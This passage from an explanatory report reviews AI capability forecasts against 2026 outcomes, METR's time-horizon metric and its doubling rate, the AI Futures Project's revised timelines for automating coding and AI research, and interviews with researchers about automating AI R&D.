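| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
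| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict anything like this, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

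Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Their record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a list of high-profile predictions that had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code that year.

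The two records differ largely because of how the forecasts were chosen. The Ledger collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and five are too few to give a useful success rate. Marking a forecast only as right or wrong also hides how late the predicted event came. Claude was writing more than 80% of new code at Anthropic by May 2026, so Amodei was wrong about the year, but not by much, at least for his own company.

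Todd's results make long timescales harder to defend. Someone who thought in 2024 that AI was thirty years from solving a Millennium problem, and now thinks it is thirty years from automating AI research, needs to explain why the new estimate is better than the old one. Todd says his own early misses came about because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it underestimates progress whenever the new trend continues.

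But although the slow forecasts were wrong, the fastest ones may be wrong too. Most of Todd's questions are about sales or benchmarks with checkable answers, and none directly tests whether AI's improvements compound. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic output by now. If we had moved every forecast earlier by as much as the mathematics forecasts were off, we would have expected those effects long ago.

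AI progress has been slower than the best-known fast forecast predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the superintelligence that their scenario put at the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029.

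### The time horizon and its doubling

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. METR times people with relevant expertise on software tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time. If H is five hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes and 98% of tasks that take about six minutes.

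The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), but it may finish a task of that difficulty in a fraction of the time.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the 210-day rate and 6.5-fold at the 135-day rate.

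In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long people would need for them, so the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

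Suppose that AI could automate research once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, or one working year. Getting there from 12 hours in February 2026 would take about 7.4 doublings. AI would reach that point in late 2028 if the horizon doubled every 135 days, and in spring 2030 if it doubled every 210 days. Uncertainty about the starting point matters almost as much. At the faster rate, the date would be late 2027 if the horizon started at 66 hours, and spring 2029 if it started at 5.3 hours.

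The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but at 135 days per doubling this would move a forecast by only about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

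A more serious problem is that the same proportional increase in human time can make tasks much harder for AI or barely harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons rose through the three-to-thirty-minute range improved less than those horizons suggest. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises almost regularly with human time, so this problem doesn't explain the growth in horizons since models passed that point.

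No one knows how long a horizon is needed to automate coding, either. In April 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. By August, he and his coauthors doubted that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

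Finally, METR's tasks may not resemble real work. Naam found far shorter time horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own work. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some requests at work may be impossible, while METR chooses tasks that can be done. Still, a model that often fails at short everyday jobs needs a lot of supervision, even if it does well on METR's tests.

METR has started to measure less tidy work. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The time horizon is still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at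 scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates in both directions. In its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later because most of the probability was spread over the years after 2027.

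| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 (all the authors) |

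In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027 because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. A company has such a researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level their original scenario reached five months later. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

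That is a large revision to base on one company's results, particularly when Anthropic withheld most of the evidence. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only about 1.2 times, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Cotra goes further than the AI Futures Project, arguing that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's finding gives superintelligence within a year if the speed-up compounds.

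The timeline depends heavily on how much progress compounds. Suppose that what used to be a year's progress now takes six months. If that pace held, ten years' worth would take five years. If each year's worth took 10% less time than the one before, all ten would take about 39 months, and if each took half as long, they would take 12 months. METR's assessment gives the present pace but not how quickly it will change, and nobody knows how many years' worth of progress superintelligence requires. Cotra's one-year figure is best read as the outcome if the feedback loop is strong and nothing slows it down.

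Todd reached a less extreme date by extrapolating Anthropic's data on the share of its research done by AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. This forecast covers research at only one company, and it leaves open whether progress would then accelerate by itself.

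Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts the arrival of "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can do. In November 2026 he put the chance of this happening before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. A typical person can't do frontier AI research, so Minimal AGI may arrive before or after that research is automated, depending on whether AI stays much better at software than at everything else.

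Sceptics disagree with these forecasts for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and Naam thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to cause runaway improvement. Others expect progress to level off because some of it came from one-time gains. For example, developers could rapidly increase spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of training. Its share of compute can grow fifty-fold from 1% to 50%, but after that it can only double.

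This argument is sound, yet other sources of progress can take over. In the data that Cotra and Denain analysed, the prediction error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at an error of around 0.7, and GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. OpenAI's models would reach 0.7 in about five months at the recent rate, or in almost three years at the earlier one. The recent rate is based on less than a year of models, so it is weak evidence about 2028, but it shows no sign of levelling off.

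### Where researchers disagree

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about automating their own field. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that most expected AI to become very good at coding first, then take over parts of research, and eventually run whole research projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

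The 25 interviewees disagreed about whether existing methods are enough to produce AI that could match human AI researchers. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected continued scaling to be enough, according to Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. At some point in their interviews, 16 of the 25 also expressed doubts about the feedback loop, so some must have expected AI to match researchers while doubting that this would start a runaway feedback loop. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

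Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched their models overcome one predicted obstacle after another, and one said that the earlier objections had "just turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which benefit when investors believe in it too. Academics also have incentives. One PhD student said that people who raised the subject at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

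The sample can't show how common each view is, because 25 of the 182 people Field invited accepted, and many of them had published on self-improving AI or came through personal contacts. Field used Claude to classify their positions on the main questions. The interviews took place before the acceleration of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

The most specific disagreement was about research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder to automate. One PhD student thought current language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Two others thought generating ideas was the easy part, and that AI would struggle to tell good ones from bad. One company researcher said models had only recently begun to be able to rank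 their own answers, and that once they could do it well, progress would no longer have to wait for people.
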